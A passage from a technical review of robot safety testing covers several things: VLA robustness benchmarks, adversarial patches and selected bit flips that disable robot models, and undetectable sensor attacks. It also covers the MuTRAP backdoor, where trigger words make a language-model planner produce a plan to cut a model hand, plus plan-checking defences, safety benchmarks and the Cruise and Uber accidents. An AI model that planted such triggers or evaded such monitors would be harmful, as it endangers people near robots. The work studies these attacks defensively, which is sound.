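Many VLA experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 of these tasks with 22 disturbances, none of them an optimised attack. The disturbances included blur, blocked views, confusing instructions and delayed commands, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79–97% of attempts without disturbances, but the average fell to 40–63% with them.

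A partly blocked view did the most damage, leaving the models with about a third of their normal success on average. Delayed commands left them with 48% of it, and dropped commands with 70%. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Under strong motion blur, one VLA kept about 68% of its normal success and another only 2%, so results from one model may not predict how another will perform.

Some newer models are more robust. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reported that success could fall from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported that ABot-M0 achieved 80% success across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, and 90% on those with sensor noise, without extra training for them. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the figure below 30% comes from the most damaging changes, while the 80% figure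 is an average across all variants.

Success rates can also hide differences in danger. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in *Blackout vs. Freeze* when they disabled one of a simulated robot's two cameras, either by turning the image black or by freezing it at the last frame. The table gives their results for the VLA π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start of a task.

| Result | Normal | Black image | Frozen image |
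|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Robot moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force stayed above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |

Both faults usually made the robot fail its task, but the frozen image made it behave far more violently. An attacker who replayed an old frame would presumably cause the same behaviour, since the model would receive the same input whether the disturbance was deliberate or accidental.

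Trials on a real arm partly confirmed the simulation. The arm failed all ten attempts with each wrist-camera fault. With the other camera black, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts, but touched something it shouldn't have in two of those nine.

### Random and chosen disturbances on the same models

Researchers can compare random and deliberate disturbances more directly by making them the same size. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* with a square patch that covered about 5% of the camera image. One version contained random noise, and the other a pattern computed to disrupt how the model interprets images. The success rates are averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

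| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

The same area of image did much more harm when someone had chosen its contents. The other two models may have held up better than OpenVLA partly because they use two cameras and it uses one, although the models differ in other ways too.

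The contrast is even greater for errors in a model's stored weights. Hardware sometimes flips a stored bit by accident, and attackers can sometimes cause such flips deliberately. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared random and deliberately selected flips on one group of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 88% to 80% after 300 random flips, but three selected flips made it fail all 50 attempts. Disabling π0, which generates its movements in a series of small steps, took about 100 selected flips.

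On a real arm, a version of π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with intact weights, 16 of 20 with random flips, and none of 20 with 100 selected flips. Gao and colleagues changed the weights in software and assumed an attacker who knows the whole model. The results therefore show how much harm selected errors can do, but not how easily anyone could cause those errors in a working robot.

Random errors can hit the same weak points that an attacker would look for, though much less often. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a test on a small language model in which about three in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. Most of the 500 trials did little damage, but 26 were catastrophic. Further analysis found single bits that could cause such a collapse alone.

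The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) added random calculation errors to a software agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner and controller both tolerated error rates of up to about one wrong bit in 10 million. Above that rate, the planner was much more fragile than the controller.

### Whether robustness carries over

If attacks and faults cause errors through the same weaknesses, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues expected this, and their experiments with classifiers supported it. Training with noise and training with adversarial images each improved resistance to both.

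Xu and colleagues found something similar when they retrained OpenVLA's image-processing component on adversarial patches. The success rate with a random patch rose from 53% to 73%, as high as with no patch. With the adversarial patch it rose from zero to 34%, and with two other kinds of attack patch it rose from about 3% in both cases to 22% and 39%. Retraining therefore removed almost all the harm from the random patch, which represents an accidental fault, but much of the harm from deliberate attacks remained.

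Robustness carries over less dependably between different kinds of disturbance. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π0 under 17 disturbances and raised its average success from 63% to 77% by training it against errors in both its inputs and its movement commands. They also trained versions against only one of these two kinds of error.

| Disturbance in the test | Original π0 | Trained on command errors only | Trained on input errors only |
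|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 21% | 41% | 91% |
| Rotated image | 73% | 64% | 94% |
| Constant bias in commands | 23% | 45% | 37% |

Training on command errors helped the model with dead pixels but made it worse with rotated images. Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness aimed at one part of the system can benefit others. That is true of some combinations, but an engineer couldn't have predicted the result for rotated images from the result for dead pixels. An older method that removes distracting parts of the image gave no benefit outside vision.

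Image classifiers show similar limits. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on one family of corruptions, such as blur, did not help with others. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for traffic signs in snow and rain, training on realistic simulated weather worked better than standard adversarial training. Carry-over seems most likely when the accidental disturbance is a random version of the attack, as with the two patches. A robot that does well against attack patches may still fail in fog.

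Attacks and faults can also occur together. In *RedVLA* (2026), attacks that add a risky object to the robot's surroundings still succeeded 88% of the time on average when the instructions were also disturbed, and 86% when the images were. In tests on image classifiers, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that a patch combined with natural noise did more harm than the patch alone. A dirty lens is therefore unlikely to protect a robot from an attack, and may make the attack more effective.

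### Detecting a disturbance with a physical model

A robot can check its sensors against the laws of motion. If the warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 metres a second and its lidar scans ten times a second, each scan should show the wall 15 centimetres closer than the last. A monitor compares the measured distance with the predicted one and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold. If the scan freezes, the residual jumps to 15 centimetres on the next scan. Feng and colleagues cite methods of this kind that detect both faults and attacks.

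How soon a monitor can detect a frozen camera depends on what it compares. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera, the VLA's commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps, but were almost unrelated to normal ones by steps 50 to 79. A monitor that checked only the commands would therefore react late, whereas one that compared the image with the arm's movement could detect the problem almost immediately. Neither would detect a frozen image while the robot was standing still, because the image is then supposed to stay the same.

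Errors smaller than the threshold also go undetected, and they can add up. If the threshold is 5 centimetres and the robot starts each prediction from its latest reading, a false signal that adds 4 centimetres per scan never triggers the alarm. After eight scans, a worker appears 32 centimetres farther away than she is, which is more than the robot's 30-centimetre safety margin. A lower threshold would catch this but also produce more false alarms on an uneven floor.

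Some attacks are impossible to detect from the readings, however good the monitor is. Fabio Pasqualetti, Florian Dörfler and Francesco Bullo analysed this problem in 2013 for systems that follow known linear equations. An attack is undetectable if

y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y is the complete set of sensor readings, x₁ is the system's real starting state, a is the attack, x₂ is another possible starting state, and 0 means no attack. If the equation holds, the readings are exactly those the system would produce without an attack if it had started from x₂.

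For example, suppose the robot finds its position only from a radio beacon, and an attacker shifts every reading by two metres from the moment the robot is switched on. The readings are identical to those of an unattacked robot that started two metres away, so better software can't detect the shift. A lidar that recognises the shelves can, provided the attacker doesn't control the lidar too.

A similar equation shows when a monitor can't tell an attack from a fault:

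y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, f, t) at every time t

where f is a fault that could plausibly occur. A beacon that someone has accidentally mounted two metres from its marked position produces the same readings as the attack. The lidar then reveals that something is wrong but not whether anyone intended it. This reasoning doesn't depend on linear equations, so it also applies to a robot with a VLA.

### Clues to the cause

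In practice, sensor readings often contain clues to whether a disturbance is an attack or a fault, because natural faults follow certain patterns. One clue is how long the disturbance lasts. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) notes that healthy sensors sometimes give wrong readings for a short time, as satellite navigation does in a tunnel. It therefore allows each sensor a limited number of wrong readings within a certain period, and treats repeated disagreement with other sensors beyond that limit as a sign of attack.

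Suppose drifting dust spoils up to five of every 100 lidar scans in the warehouse, and engineers allow five bad scans per 100 before an alarm sounds. Brief dust clouds then no longer cause alarms. But a lidar window that stays dirty exceeds the allowance without any attack, and an attacker can stay within the allowance by falsifying no more than five scans. Five consecutive false scans last half a second, long enough for the robot to hit the worker. The safety controller therefore needs a stricter limit than the one used to diagnose the cause.

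Timing can be another clue, because an attacker may wait until someone is in danger. If a person is in the robot's path 1% of the time, the probability that three unrelated sensor dropouts all happen while someone is there is one in a million. This would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove an attack, because the person might be causing the dropouts. For example, dark trousers reflect little light, and footsteps may stir up dust.

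Stored weights can provide stronger evidence. A checksum, a short number calculated from the weights, can show that they have changed but not why. The location of the changes may help distinguish an attack from random errors. Gao and colleagues found that the most damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers, and that two parts that mattered greatly in one model contained 5.3% of the weights they considered. The chance that three independent random errors among those weights would all fall in these two parts is 0.053³, or about one in 6,700. A technician would still have to rule out a damaged memory chip, which can also cause errors close together.

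The model's internal activity may also help to distinguish attacks from faults. Xu and colleagues found that a random patch hardly changed which parts of an image OpenVLA gave most weight to, while an adversarial patch drew most of the model's attention to itself. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposes a defence that works on a VLA's internal representations while it runs, without changing its images or weights. Such methods could help to recognise attack patches, but an unusual internal pattern does not prove intent, and an attacker who knew the method could try to avoid it.

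Evidence from outside the sensors sometimes distinguishes attacks from faults more clearly. A garbled message suggests interference on the line, while a correctly formed command with an invalid signature suggests either an intruder or a technician who forgot to renew a key. Access records can often show which.

### Why the cause matters for the response

The robot has to react before anyone knows the cause, so the cause matters mainly for what people do afterwards. If dirt or wear caused the problem, a technician can clean, recalibrate or replace the sensor on one robot while the others keep working. If an attacker forged the signals reaching a lidar, every robot with the same lidar model may be vulnerable, so the operator has to protect the whole fleet and preserve evidence. If the attacker got in through the network, the operator also has to patch the software and revoke the access the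 attacker used.

Mistaking an attack for a fault can make matters worse. A restart may erase the evidence and leave the weakness in place. If a technician recalibrates the robot while an attack is shifting the beacon signal by two metres, the error stays in the robot's map after the attack stops.

Automatic adaptation could carry a similar risk. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) describes a method that adapts a VLA while it works. Across three groups of LIBERO tasks with images corrupted by disruptions such as blur and fog, it raised one small model's average success rate from 74% to 79%. This is a useful gain, but an attacker who controls what the camera sees might also be able to influence how the model adapts.

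Mistaking a fault for an attack is also harmful. An operator who treats one dirty window as an attack might halt 250 robots unnecessarily, and the robotaxi stoppages showed that a mass halt can itself create dangers. If any suspected attack shuts down the fleet, an attacker can stop every robot by making one look compromised.

Comparing robots helps show how far a problem extends, but not always what caused it. Forty robots that fail in the same minute probably share a cause, which could be an intruder or a bad update from the manufacturer. The timing flaw is on every robot and needs a patch across the fleet even if nobody has exploited it. So the number of robots to repair depends on how many have the weakness, while revoking access and calling the police make sense only if someone may have acted deliberately.

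Until the cause is clear, the operator can take steps that make sense for either an attack or a fault, such as copying the logs before a restart, disconnecting the affected robot from the network and sending another robot down the same aisle. If the second robot's lidar shows the same error in the same place, cleaning the first robot's lidar window won't fix it.

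## What tests on robots and simulators can show about failures

Sending a second robot down the same aisle is a simple test because it changes only the robot. Engineers can also provoke failures deliberately, ideally before a robot enters service, using four main methods.

| Method | What testers vary | What they record | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | The type, place, time and duration of a fault | How the error spreads and what the robot does | A worse outcome than in the same run without the fault |
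| Scenario search | The surroundings, such as where people walk | How close the robot comes to an accident | A collision or a broken safety limit |
| Adversarial testing | Instructions, signals or training data chosen to cause harm | Whether the robot plans or carries out the harmful act | The attacker's goal is reached |
| Physical trials | Any of these, on a real machine | Movement, contact, force and damage | Unwanted contact, a dropped object or an unfinished task |

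### Where engineers inject faults

Engineers can inject faults into hardware, software or sensor data. For hardware faults, they flip bits in memory or in a processor's results, usually simulating the flips in software so that they can repeat them exactly. For software faults, they overwrite a variable, delay a message or crash a program. For sensor faults, they blacken, freeze or distort the data before the model receives it. The test suite *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), for example, delays or freezes one of a simulated robot's cameras while the other stays current, so the model receives images from different moments.

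A joint fault can make a robot fail at its task even after the joint recovers. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a test in which one joint locks for a set number of steps and then works normally again. The longer the joint was locked, the less often the robot finished its task afterwards, because it had drifted into positions that its training didn't cover.

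### A campaign for the warehouse robot

Suppose the engineers want to know how the warehouse robot's safety controller responds to outdated scans. They first choose the fault, an old scan with a new timestamp, and insert it in the link between the lidar and the safety controller. They then choose how far the robot is from a worker standing in the aisle when the fault starts, and how long the fault lasts.

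Next, they run the simulation without the fault. The robot approaches at 1.5 metres a second, detects the worker at 1.2 metres and stops 0.3 metres from her. They then repeat the run with the same starting positions and random numbers, but add the fault. If the robot hits the worker only in the second run, the fault caused the collision.

Finally, they classify each run as no effect, task failure, safe stop or harm. The table adds two other faults for comparison. It assumes that the controller stops the robot if no scan arrives for 0.2 seconds.

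| Fault | When it starts | Duration | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scan repeated | Worker 5 metres away | 0.5 seconds | The robot stops 0.3 metres from her, as usual | No effect |
| Old scan repeated | Worker 1.5 metres away | 0.3 seconds | The robot stops 0.15 metres from her | No effect |
| Old scan repeated | Worker 1.5 metres away | 0.5 seconds | The robot hits her at about 0.7 metres a second | Harm |
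| No scans at all | Worker 5 metres away | 2 seconds | The controller notices the silence and stops the robot | Safe stop |
| Frozen camera image | Arm reaching for a box in an empty aisle | 5 seconds | The gripper closes beside the box | Task failure |

Losing the scans altogether is less dangerous here than receiving old ones, because the controller can detect when scans stop arriving. In the second row, the fault halved the robot's safety margin, but the run still counts as "no effect", so the engineers should record the closest distance as well as the class.

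The share of runs that end in harm is not a failure rate, because the engineers decided how often each fault would occur. To estimate a rate, they need to know how often the faults occur in use:

harm per hour = the sum, over all faults, of (occurrences per hour × share of occurrences that end in harm)

If a robot's scans freeze once every 500 hours, at moments spread evenly over ordinary trips, and 2% of those freezes harm someone, the robot harms someone about once every 25,000 hours. The 2% would not apply to freezes caused by an attacker, who could choose moments when harm is more likely.

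### Random and guided injection in self-driving software

Most randomly injected faults cause no notable failure, so random testing is a slow way to find the ones that do. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) compared random injection with a guided method on two simulated self-driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from the Chinese company Baidu. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

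The guided method uses a quantity called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

The safety margin δ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything (d_safe) minus the distance it needs to stop (d_stop). A fault is critical if δ is above zero without the fault and at or below zero with it. Simulating every possible fault would take too long, so Jha and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on earlier runs to predict how each fault would change the car's movement. They then simulated only the faults the network predicted to be critical.

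How dangerous a fault is can depend on when it occurs. In one of their examples, a car is travelling on a motorway at 33.5 metres a second and accelerating when another vehicle changes lanes in front of it, which cuts the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer brake in time, but the same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

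| | Random injection | Guided injection |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | About 5,000 | 561 |
| Runs that became hazardous | 0 | 460 (82%) |
| Time | Several weeks | 4 hours to find the faults, about 54 to simulate them |

Jha and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 3,690 times by comparing the 4 hours their search took with the 615 days it would have taken to simulate all 98,400 faults on their list. This figure leaves out the 54 hours of simulation, and including them reduces the speed-up to about 250 times, which is still very useful.

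The comparison with random injection is also uneven, because the two methods were tested on different software with different kinds of faults. The random trials included 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor running Nvidia's software, while the guided faults set the outputs of Baidu's software to extreme or wrong values. There were 98,400 such faults in each of three driving scenarios, or 295,200 in total, and at least 460 of these were hazardous. Picking 5,000 at random from that list should therefore have produced about eight hazards. Random injection would still have been far less efficient than guided injection, but it would probably have found some hazards.

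About 1.9% of the bit flips changed the car's driving commands, and none of those changes led to a hazard. New sensor data arrived several times a second, so the software usually replaced a wrong command before it had much effect. Another 7.35% of the bit flips made the software crash or hang, which a backup system would have to handle.

Guided injection shows that dangerous faults exist, but the 82% figure does not measure how often they will occur. The figure also depends on the surroundings. In one of the three scenarios, no other vehicle was in the car's lane, and the search found no critical faults.

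### Automated search for dangerous scenarios

Testers can also leave the robot intact and search for conditions in which it fails. In the warehouse simulator, they might vary the worker's walking speed, where she enters the aisle, the floor's grip, the lighting and the processor load. Ten values for each would give 100,000 combinations, which would take 69 days to run at one minute each.

A search program starts with perhaps 100 random combinations, simulates each one, and scores it by the robot's smallest safety margin during the run. It then makes small changes to the lowest-scoring combinations and runs the simulation again. Over many rounds, it moves towards situations where the margin falls below zero. This works only if the score changes gradually. If the program recorded only "collision" or "no collision", a near miss would get the same score as an uneventful trip.

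The testers' choices limit what the search can find. If they don't vary the worker's height, the search will never reveal that the robot misses people who are bending down. If they set the limits too wide, it may report a collision with someone running at 15 metres a second, faster than any human. A search that finds no collision is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have got stuck testing similar situations and missed a dangerous one.

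### Faults in robots controlled by learned models

Xie and colleagues injected random calculation errors into a software agent that plays Minecraft. The agent uses a language model to plan each task once or a few times, and a smaller controller then chooses hundreds of individual actions. The researchers repeated each trial at least 100 times and counted a task as failed if the agent hadn't completed it within 12,000 steps.

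In the paper's detailed results, the planner's success rate fell sharply at about two wrong bits in 100 million, a lower limit than the one in 10 million given in the introduction. The controller held up until about one in 10,000, an error rate roughly 5,000 times higher. The paper attributes this difference partly to how often each part runs. A bad plan can mislead the agent for a long time, whereas the controller can correct a bad action at the next step. Errors also did little harm while the agent looked for trees, but much more while it was chopping one down.

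Xie and colleagues also added a low-overhead circuit that sets any impossibly large result to zero. At an error rate of one in 100,000, it raised the planner's success rate on one task from 0% to 85%. But they measured only whether the agent finished its task and how much energy it used. In a physical robot, a wrong action might injure someone even if the robot recovered and completed the task.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, used a design closer to that of the warehouse campaign. A simulated arm had to pick up a block and put it in a marked place. Joy compared two planners, a language model and a fixed program, in 75 runs each with the same random numbers, starting positions and faults. The faults were old sensor data, a slipping grip, targets out of reach and corrupted plans, and some runs combined old data with a slipping grip.

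| Faults | Language model | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| All except corrupted plans | 33 of 60 runs succeeded | 33 of 60 |
| Corrupted plans | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

In every pair of runs without corrupted plans, the two planners either both succeeded or both failed. Someone who tested only the language model might have blamed it for the 27 failures, but the other planner, a simple program, failed in all of the paired runs too. This is a strong reason to include a second planner in such tests.

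The second row is less informative. The fixed program never converts its plan into text, so the corruption couldn't affect it. When the language model's plan was corrupted, a checking step rejected it and the arm did not move. This counts as a failure in Joy's success rate, like a dropped block, although the warehouse engineers would class it as a safe stop.

Joy also found that an injected fault may differ from the intended one. The sensor data was supposed to be about 0.6, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds old, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner asked for data. The data was therefore 0.5 seconds old in every run. Readers given only the intended delays could have concluded that the arm could cope with data 1.5 seconds old.

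### The planted trigger and the plan checker

In adversarial testing, people or programs look for inputs that make a robot do harm, and testers count how often those inputs work. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that researchers at Binghamton University in New York presented two such studies at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. One is about an attack on a robot's planner and the other is about a defence.

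*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks planners that turn a request such as "serve an apple" into a list of steps. Many robots use a general language model on a central server, with a small set of added parameters that adapt it to the robot's job. The researchers assumed an attacker who can influence the training of those parameters but cannot touch the robot or the central model. They planted a hidden behaviour that certain trigger words would activate.

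The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. With a trigger in the request, the models produced every step of the harmful plan in 97.3–100% of cases. Without one, they behaved correctly in at least 99.4% of cases. The researchers also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a simulator, covering six household tasks. Average success was slightly higher after the attack than before it, rising from 68.8% to 70.7% for one model, so a buyer who tested the robot only on normal requests would not have noticed anything wrong.

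They then connected a compromised planner to a real robot arm on a wheeled base. A toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand lay on the table. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger, the robot followed a plan whose last step was to cut the hand. This shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed. The high percentages apply to plans written as text.

The results also suggest that defenders could find the behaviour by testing unrelated words. A version with ten triggers reacted to such words up to 2.5% of the time. If each word has an independent 2.5% chance of setting off the behaviour, a tester who tries 100 words has about a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. Versions with fewer triggers may react less often.

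As a defence, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) used a second language model in *PROTEA* to check plans before and during execution. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into 750 household plans from a simulator. The harmful steps came one after another in the easiest cases. At least five harmless steps separated them in the hardest cases, where a robot might pour detergent into a glass and, much later, empty the glass into a coffee maker.

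Six language models checked plans for harm. When they read the whole plan at once, at least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the share of harmful plans each model caught ranged from 51% to 96%. PROTEA instead removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one step at a time and updates a record of where everything is. This helped the three weakest models, which had missed many steps scattered through the plans, but made the other three worse.

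| Checker | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

These models received one step at a time and flagged odd or wasteful actions, such as switching on a light when another was already on, as dangerous. All six checkers are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms is likely to remain.

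False alarms would also be a bigger problem in use than in the test. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a warehouse where one plan in 10,000 is harmful, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The two studies don't show that PROTEA would have protected the model hand. Altaweel and colleagues tested it on plans they had altered themselves, not on the compromised planner's output. Their six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and injury to animals, but not cutting a person. PROTEA also needs a written plan, which the warehouse robot's VLA does not produce.

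### Refusal, incompetence and safety

Safety benchmarks test many robots in the same set of dangerous situations so that researchers can compare the robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews three benchmarks for household robots, all run in simulators.

| Benchmark | Contents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous | Up to 69% of detailed hazardous tasks led to danger, and agents refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions |
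| AGENTSAFE | 45 scenarios and 1,350 hazardous tasks | Even agents that recognised hazards well almost never refused |
| IS-Bench | 161 scenarios with 388 risks | Prompting agents to think about safety made them safer but worse at their tasks |

If the 69% and the 5–10% apply to the same agent, it neither refused nor completed the dangerous act in 21–26% of cases. It may have tried and failed. An unskilled agent will rarely complete a dangerous task when asked to, but that is not a reason to call it safe.

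Suppose two robots each receive 100 dangerous instructions. Both carry out 40, but the first refuses the other 60, while the second attempts them and fails, sometimes dropping a pan of hot oil halfway through. A benchmark that reports only the completion rate would rank the robots equally. The second is more dangerous because its failed attempts can also cause harm, and it could complete more of the instructions as its skills improve. A useful benchmark therefore reports refusals, failed attempts and completed acts separately. It also includes harmless tasks, because a robot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

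The order of actions matters as well. A robot that mops up a spill after someone has walked through it has not protected that person, even though the floor ends up dry. *IS-Bench* (2025) gives agents household tasks in which dangers arise along the way, and checks whether they deal with each danger before or after a particular risky step. In *EMBGuard* (2026), some safety conditions must hold at every step and others only at the end.

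Feng and colleagues call for more of these closed-loop tests, in which the surroundings respond to what the robot does. These tests would be clearly better than asking a model whether a written plan is dangerous. But in the examples from IS-Bench, an action is a whole step such as "wipe the sink", so the test can show a bad decision but not whether the robot braked too late or squeezed too hard.

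### Task success and physical outcomes

A wrong output does not always lead to physical harm. In Jha and colleagues' bit-flip trials, 0.02% of the faults made the car misclassify an object, and none of these mistakes changed its driving commands. Conversely, a robot can finish its task and still do damage in the process.

In the camera tests by Suh and colleagues, the physical results also depended heavily on when the fault began. When the wrist image froze at the start, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in none of its simulated attempts, and 36% involved hard contact. When the image froze only after the gripper had closed on the object, the model succeeded in 69% of attempts, and 2% involved hard contact. Injecting every fault at the start would therefore have overstated the danger of a later one.

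They also tried training the model with blacked-out images and replacing the faulty camera's data inside the model. Both remedies raised task success in some conditions but could increase unwanted contact or disturb nearby objects. An engineer who looked only at success rates might therefore choose a remedy that makes the robot more dangerous.

### From simulators to real robots

A simulator includes only the physics built into it. Jha and colleagues' calculation of stopping distance, for example, left out skidding, weather and the state of the road. Simulated forces can also be unrealistic. In Joy's simulator, an ordinary grip produced forces of 2,000–2,600 newtons, about the weight of a quarter of a tonne. Joy therefore counted a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons. That threshold is useful for comparing runs in the same simulator, but it cannot show whether a person would be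 hurt.

Simulators can also hide timing problems. Some pause the simulated world until the robot's software has responded, so a simulated worker stands still while the processor is busy and the timing flaw never causes a collision. To find the flaw, engineers have to keep the simulated world moving while the software runs or add the delay themselves.

Physical trials avoid these problems, but they are slow, and testers have to use dummies, low speeds or soft objects to protect people. Suh and colleagues ran 450 simulated attempts for each camera fault but only ten on a real arm. When the camera not on the wrist went black, the real arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts, compared with 29% in simulation. The real and simulated tests used different arms and tasks, so the simulator may not explain the gap. When an image froze, the simulated arm also moved closer to the limits of its joints, which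 the real arm did not do consistently.

Even if a robot succeeds in ten out of ten trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A sensible use of physical trials is therefore to check the simulator, by repeating some of its worst cases and some of its harmless ones on the real robot.

### Different results from the same test

The same test can give different results between runs because programs may exchange messages at slightly different moments and learned models often select among several actions at random. A single collision after a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused it.

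Jha and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times without any fault, then counted how often a faulty run brought the car closer to an obstacle, or farther from the centre of its lane, than any of those 50 runs. For Baidu's software, this happened in 46% of runs with steering faults and 7% of runs with throttle faults. Even if a fault had no effect, a new run would have a 1 in 51 chance of being more extreme than all 50 on each measure, and so at most about a 4% chance of being more extreme on at least one. The steering faults clearly had an effect, but the throttle result is not far above what chance alone could produce.

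Repeating a test also makes the measured success rate more precise. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, the measured rate was 85% after 20 runs, 92.5% after 80 and 89.5% after 200. They say that 100 runs give a margin of error of 3–5%, but the standard formula gives nearly 6 percentage points either way for a success rate of 90%. If engineers test two versions of a robot 100 times each, a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

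Fixing the random numbers, as Joy did, makes runs easier to compare, but it can make a result look more certain than it is. A robot that stops in time for a worker in one fixed run may fail to in another where the worker starts 10 centimetres to the left. Engineers therefore need both matched pairs of runs and many different starting conditions.

### Testing faults and attacks together

Most of these campaigns test either faults or attacks. Joy combined two faults but included no attack, and Al Nahian and colleagues tested their trigger on a robot that was otherwise working normally. *RedVLA* and *The Unseen Adversaries* combined attacks with disturbed inputs, and the attacks remained effective in both. The disturbances affected images or instructions, but a warehouse robot can also have worn brakes, a blind sensor or an overloaded processor.

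Testing each cause separately can miss a failure completely. The majority vote among three distance sensors is an example.

| | No attack | One sensor receives false signals |
|---|---|---|
| All windows clean | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| One other window dirty | The robot stops | The robot hits the worker |

A safety team that tests only dirty windows and a security team that tests only false signals would both pass this robot. Testing 20 faults and 20 attacks separately takes 40 tests, but testing every fault with every attack takes 400, and varying the timing adds more. Attack-fault trees can shorten the list, because any minimal cut set that contains both a fault and an attack is a combination worth testing. The warehouse robot's engineers could start with pairs whose fault is easy to see from outside, such as a dirty window, since an attacker can wait for those.

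## What accidents, bug records and vulnerability records show about causes

Unlike tests of this kind, accident reports, bug reports and vulnerability records give some evidence of which causes are common in use, because they describe failures and flaws in real machines and code. Accident reports are the most detailed, and the best of them let readers separate causes in sensing, software, specification and organisation.

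### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what Cruise had told regulators.

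The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian correctly until the other car hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It did not account for the possibility that the other car would hit her. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, the last moment at which braking could have avoided the collision. It started braking 0.25 seconds before the collision and hit her at about 8.3 metres a second. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards.

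The robotaxi drove on for several reasons. Its lidars detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, even though a camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again after standing still for less than a tenth of a second. It stopped for good only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the car registered as a malfunction.

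Exponent found no evidence of reported hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. Under Avižienis and colleagues' definitions, the wrong position was still an error, and a rule that let the car move without locating the woman looks like a specification fault. Koopman and Widen also call it highly problematic to move a vehicle before locating a pedestrian it has just struck.

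Exponent wrote that "it is not possible to assign a single root cause to this incident", but it named the side-impact mistake as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. That ranking is debatable, since a car with a correct map would presumably have stayed where it was.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table follows the timeline in the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

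| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternated between a stationary object and traffic in the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was riding along the next lane |
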